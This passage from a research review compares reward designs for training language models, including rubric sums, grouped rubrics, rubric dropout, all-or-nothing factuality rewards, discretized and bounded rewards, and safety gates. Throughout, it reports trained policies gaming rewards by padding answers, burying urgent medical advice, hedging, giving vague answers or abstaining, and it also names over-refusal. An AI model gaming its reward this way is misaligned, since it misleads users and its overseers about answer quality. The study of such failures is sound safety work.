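Shan and Shao list over-refusal as another form of rubric gaming, in which a policy declines valid requests to satisfy a safety criterion. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied would probably discourage this, because a bare refusal contains almost nothing they reward. They are more likely to encourage answers that say too much and add a warning at the end.

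### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding the verdicts together. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right. Training on the weighted sum of the verdicts raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

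The trained policy responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long answer.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no larger a change than rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

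The parked-car question shows how the sum allows this. Suppose its rubric gives 3 points for leaving out details that would help a thief, 2 for describing the common methods in general terms, and 1 for each of four tips on protecting a car. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group related criteria and give a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. Here the first two criteria form one group, worth 5 points, and the four tips form another, worth 4.

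| Answer | Points added separately | Points with grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General overview | 5 | 5 |
| Overview with one detail too specific, plus four tips | 6 | 4 |
| General overview, plus two tips | 7 | 5 |
| General overview, plus four tips | 9 | 9 |

Summing the judgements lets four easy tips outweigh the harmful detail, so the second answer scores higher than the first. Grouping the judgements reverses this order. It also makes the reward coarser, because adding only two tips no longer earns any credit.

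The reversal depends on the points, because the two groups' points are still added together. With six tips instead of four, the answer with the harmful detail would earn 6 points and win again. A gate on the safety criterion, like those some developers use in safety training, would prevent this.

In general, if $q_i$ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion $i$, the grouped reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

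where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight. Suppose a group has three criteria and the policy meets each one independently. The benefit of improving on the first is then $s\,p_2\,p_3$, where $s$ is the group's share of the total weight and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the chances of meeting the other two. The benefit is small unless the policy usually meets the rest of the group. It is $0.04s$ if the policy meets each of the other two criteria 20% of the time, and $0.81s$ if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, a criterion has the same value whatever else the answer contains.

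The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The next table compares it with other ways of combining the criteria.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added separately | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
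| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, all groups merged into one verdict | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Every alternative, even a single verdict on the whole rubric, beat the weighted sum on both measures. That verdict was so coarse that all the answers tied in about two-thirds of GRPO's comparison groups. The overall score did about as well as ProRubric without any grouping, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' result.

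Other changes hardly helped. When the researchers limited the length of answers, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was only 27.1. When they reweighted the criteria but still added the scores together, it was 25.3. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning.

Changing how the verdicts combine recovered between 32% and 39% of the lost appropriateness. Part of the remaining loss probably occurs because few criteria penalise unnecessary material, a problem Mahmoud and colleagues identified. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the original model. Fine-tuning the model to imitate a set of released answers, with no rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it also lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by almost six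 points, while ProRubric did not change it.

The damage varied by subject. On a similar measure, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Two judges who saw no rubric both preferred the original model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without changing them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

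### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the criteria and the weighted sum but ignore a random subset of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Because any criterion may be missing at a given step, a shortcut that exploits one criterion is no longer reliably rewarded.

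If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, every answer's lead over its group shrinks on average by the same factor, $1-f$, which GRPO's division by the spread cancels. What changes is the noise. If $\delta_k$ is how far an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ lies above the group average, the variance of its lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Two answers might each lead their group by one point, one because of a single criterion and the other by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average half a point, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.16, so training gets a steadier signal from the answer that is slightly better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation. The larger noise would also affect an answer that is better only because it gets the critical decision right.

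They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Share of criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
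| | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but hardly changed the best score in medicine. In science, even the policy with 50% dropout ended far below its peak. In another test on medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none.

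Similar criteria can weaken dropout, because one may keep rewarding a shortcut after another is dropped. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded criteria together. At the same overall dropout rate, this further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

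POW3R, a method that gives extra weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, had the opposite effect. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, its late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Yazdani and colleagues found that the same method beat the weighted sum by about 0.9 points, but they measured the share of rubric criteria that answers met. The two experiments used different models and data, so they don't directly conflict. Still, Rubric Response Theory also relies on how well each criterion separates answers, so the difference is a reason to check it with judges who don't use the rubric.

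In the science experiment, ordinary training reached 67.5 before it declined, so stopping at that peak would have done more than dropout. The peak is hard to recognise during training because the training judge's scores keep rising. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the same policy when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, while that judge's scores were still rising. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

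## When is a coarse label the better choice?

Policies trained on rubrics learned to collect partial credit for answers with serious faults. A label that gives no partial credit prevents this, which is one reason a developer might want fewer levels.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used an all-or-nothing label to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared each answer with the most relevant passages. The answer scored 1 if the Qwen model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

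The main baseline was VeriScore, a continuous reward. It splits an answer into claims, checks each one against the documents and rewards the share that the documents support. Another baseline used a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

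| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore, continuous | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The coarse reward cut errors more than VeriScore did, especially on short questions, without the large drop on AlpacaEval that came with VeriScore. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). Results for a 4-billion-parameter model were similar, except that its average on the ten tests fell by half a point.

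Chen and colleagues argue that a continuous reward is easier to exploit than an all-or-nothing one because it can rise without any errors being corrected. Suppose an answer makes eight true claims and two false ones, for a VeriScore of 0.8. Adding ten obvious or irrelevant true claims raises the score to 0.9, while the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until both errors are gone. The policy trained on VeriScore drifted towards vague, high-level answers that were hard to fault.

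The all-or-nothing reward has a weakness too. It can favor answers that say less, because they contain less to contradict. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was only a third as strong, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

On short questions, "I don't know" earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, while an attempt earns 1 only if it is right. Abstaining is therefore never worse than answering, just as refusing is never worse under a reward for safety alone. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test. It was right on 40.2% of those it attempted, up from 22.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the drift penalty, which is smallest when the policy keeps its right answers and replaces the wrong ones. Much of the improvement on short questions probably comes from counting abstentions as passes, and a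 reward with more levels could do that too.

Two further variants give more direct evidence about the number of levels. When the same Qwen model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy exploited that model's bias towards certain styles of answer. This is the closest comparison of a fine label with a coarse one, and it favours the coarse one. But the position of the cutoff mattered too. Turning VeriScore into a yes/no label with a cutoff of 0.5 also made general answers worse. An answer can pass that cutoff with nearly half its claims unsupported, so padding can still turn a fail into a pass.

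### Can judges tell the levels apart?

Extra levels help only if the human or model judges can tell them apart. Judges often agree more on whether an answer is unsafe than on how unsafe it is. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a person and a language model graded the severity of answers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi from 1 to 5. Their agreement rose to a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 when the researchers merged the grades into safe (1 or 2) and unsafe (3 to 5).

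Most disagreement over graded labels seems to occur in the middle of the scale. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a human reviewer checked a sample of about 120 labels from a language model. The reviewer changed none of the yes/no verdicts but changed 16 of the five-level severity grades, including 15 of the 19 answers graded 4. At grades 1 and 5, the reviewer agreed with 97 to 98% of the labels.

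Merging levels tends to raise agreement even if the judges are no better, so raw agreement figures overstate the case for coarse labels. *PersistBench* (2026) had three language models score 30 samples on scales of different lengths. All three gave the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13.3% on a ten-point one. But judges picking scores at random would all match 4% and 1% of the time, so a large drop was to be expected. The normalised variance of the scores, which adjusts for the length of the scale, rose only from 0.073 to 0.088.

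*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between people and language models with a statistic that doesn't depend on exact matches. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the two groups' average scores, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. The scale from 0 to 5 also had the highest agreement on toxic language. However, raters could use fractions on every scale, so someone scoring from 0 to 5 could still write 3.7. The study therefore varied the range of the scale without restricting raters to fewer levels, and it did not include a yes/no label.

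*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the number of levels. Seven language models rated dialogues for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, and the researchers estimated what share of the variation in measured quality was real rather than measurement error. That share was 0.57 to 0.87 with three levels, 0.90 to 0.95 with five, and 0.81 to 0.97 with seven, which was not a consistent improvement over five. For this task, three levels were too few and seven were probably more than necessary.

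A high figure of this kind doesn't mean the judge is right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the figure depends partly on which samples the judge scores, and recommends checking verdicts against known answers. In the paper's own check, a judge working through a yes/no checklist marked 10.4% of missing elements as present, but only 0.1% of present elements as missing. Repeating the judgement wouldn't necessarily reveal such a bias. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), one model graded the same answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of rubric items, which shows only that it was consistent.

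Yes/no labels aren't always reliable either. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, annotators' agreement on whether an answer was harmful averaged a kappa of just 0.31, and only 0.09 for answers expressing pity. When people in the same study graded prompts, their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

A yes/no label can turn a disagreement about how harmful an answer is into opposite verdicts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labelled 1,050 answers. All three agreed on 90% of them, but one person called 103 harmful and the other 161. Agreement also depends on the question. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people rating online comments agreed much more about respect (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about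 dehumanising language (0.55), although both ratings used ordered scales.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a rater's grades reflect severity. Some raters use only the ends of a scale, while others cluster around a favourite score, and the researchers warn that such habits can lead to models that refuse harmless requests. The test compares each grade with separate yes/no verdicts, for example from trained raters. If the grades reflect severity, the share of items judged unsafe should rise from each grade to the next. Where two neighbouring grades have the same share, merging them would lose little information about which answers are unsafe.

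### When equally good answers get different scores

A judge can rank every better answer above every worse one and still produce scores that are too fine, because they separate equally correct answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a popular reward model scored answers to a question asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. The model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both had won titles. It gave Jack Sock, who had not, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. The gap between the two correct answers rewards a policy for preferring famous names.

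Their theory shows why good ranking isn't enough. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and each score is off by up to half a step. A better answer then always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost always get different scores, and a policy can learn whatever causes the difference. Treating small gaps as ties only partly helps. With the best tolerance, two-thirds of a step, the developer would recognise 89% of true ties but miss 22% of real one-step differences. If quality has only two levels, a cutoff midway between them avoids both mistakes.

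In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them. They score each answer several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, which shows how uncertain the score is. They then group answers whose scores are probably about equal and give the groups rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on, from worst to best.

To test this, they trained a reward model on comparisons, four in five of which favoured answers that followed the instructions, while the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A Llama policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge constantly and followed instructions less well. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved most of the policy's performance. With four existing reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none clearly worse, although one run with grouped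 scores still collapsed on mathematics.

Simply splitting the scores at the median worked much less well than grouping them. On a benchmark where several answers are equally good, one reward model scored a good answer clearly above a bad one 99.2% of the time before grouping, 97.4% after grouping, and 67.6% after a median split. Grouping also discards the distances between scores, which would be a poor way to treat severe harm. Scores of −20, −1 and 0 could become 0, 1 and 2, putting a disastrous answer only one step below a mediocre one.

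### Flattening the reward above a threshold

Developers can instead keep a fine score but pay less for raising it once an answer is good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the reward

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an acceptable reference answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the chance that raters would prefer the answer to the reference.

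Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. If the drift penalty has a weight of 1, training on the raw score makes the second answer about 10 times as likely relative to the first as before. Training on $u$ makes it only 1.01 times as likely. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so treating them almost alike does little harm. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", so an answer that already seemed clearly more harmless than this would earn little extra reward by becoming more cautious.

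The formula also changes the result when developers sum rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. With the same penalty weight of 1, the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because adding logarithms multiplies the chances (0.81 against 0.45). In experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness, summing the transformed rewards gave better results than summing raw scores, whatever the strength of the drift penalty.

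Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm and used $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which can't exceed 1. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards. The policy trained on raw scores beat the original model on only 0.1% of AlpacaEval prompts after an adjustment for length. The policy trained on the bounded reward won 70.8%, and the one trained on the logarithmic version won 47.6%, slightly worse than no training. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average produced a 0% win rate, perhaps because the average, and therefore the limit, rises as the policy exploits the reward model.

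Bounding the reward did little to improve each run's best checkpoint, so its main benefit was preventing a later collapse. The effect was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no second network to destabilise. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the group's spread, which enlarges small differences again and can undo the flattening. A yes/no label avoids this because answers on the same side of the cutoff get exactly the same score.

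### Violations that helpfulness cannot buy back

There is also a moral argument for a coarse label. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, it seems wrong for a helpful enough answer to make up for it. Adding weighted rewards sets an exchange rate between harm and helpfulness, however heavily harm is weighted. A yes/no verdict used as a gate avoids this, because an answer that fails gets no credit for being helpful.

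Softer rules do allow some trade-off between safety and helpfulness. If a violation subtracts 10 points and answering adds 0.6 points of helpfulness, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is below 6%. The transformed rewards allow a similar trade-off. Suppose a refusal has a 99% chance of being acceptable on harmlessness but only a 0.5% chance on helpfulness, while full instructions have chances of 1% and 99%. Multiplying each pair gives about 0.005 for the refusal and 0.01 for the instructions, so the instructions score higher.

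Taken literally, though, the firm rule would forbid almost everything, since nearly every answer has some chance of contributing to harm. Someone has to decide how much chance is too much, and that calls for a graded measurement. If passing a harmful answer is $L$ times as bad as failing a harmless one, the best policy is to fail an answer when its chance of being harmful exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+L}$$

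The cutoff for refusing a request is a 50% chance of harm if answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equally bad, and 1% if answering the harmful one is 99 times as bad ($L = 99$). With a graded score, developers can apply a strict cutoff to weapons and a looser one to crude jokes, and can change either cutoff without collecting new labels. Llama 2's gate already applied a cutoff of 0.15 to a continuous safety score.

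Choosing $L$ brings back an exchange rate, so the firm rule doesn't avoid the tradeoff altogether. But people set this rate in advance, and the policy can't make a harmful answer acceptable by making it more useful. The cutoff also has to suit the judge. In *K-Bench* (2026), three language-model judges ranked nine AI systems almost identically, but their average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38, so a cutoff of 6 would probably be much stricter with one judge than with another.

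A reward can set a firm safety threshold and still grade the answers that fall below it. Suppose an answer's reward is its helpfulness $h$ if its graded safety $s$ is at least 0.9, and $s - 1$ otherwise. Of the five answers about parked cars, the general overview gets 0.7, the refusal with advice 0.3, the flat refusal 0, the overview with one detail too specific −0.3, and full instructions −1. Every unsafe answer scores below every safe one, but a policy that writes only unsafe answers still gets more reward for less harmful ones. If the judge sometimes wrongly lowers the general overview's safety to 0.7, refusing with advice has the higher expected reward only when this happens more than 40% of the time.

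### Conditions that favour each kind of label

Fine labels work better when the measurement is exact. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, used either as a continuous score or as a pass/fail label. All the models did equally well on the test that required an overlap of one half. On stricter tests, the models trained on pass/fail labels fell behind, and giving them more attempts per photograph did not help. The continuous reward came with its own training algorithm, which may account for some of the difference.

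Continuous scores can still mislead if they measure something other than the goal. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a search agent rewarded for word overlap between its answer and the correct one. The score prevented ties, but the agent learned to make needless tool calls and its training collapsed. According to the same work, a pass/fail reward is adequate when the task itself is pass/fail and the model already succeeds some of the time.

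Safety judgements are rarely exact, so a yes/no label is a good choice when acceptable answers are about equally safe and the model being trained already writes some of them, particularly if finer scores would mostly reflect style. It is a poor choice when nearly every answer fails, or when some failures are far more harmful than others and the judge can tell which.

Developers who collect graded labels can decide later whether to reduce them to yes/no labels. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators graded difficult prompts on a four-point harm scale, which the researchers reduced to "safe" and "harmful" for training. They suggest that future training should preserve the graded uncertainty, which is possible because they recorded it. Developers who collect only yes/no labels usually have to ask the raters again if they want grades.
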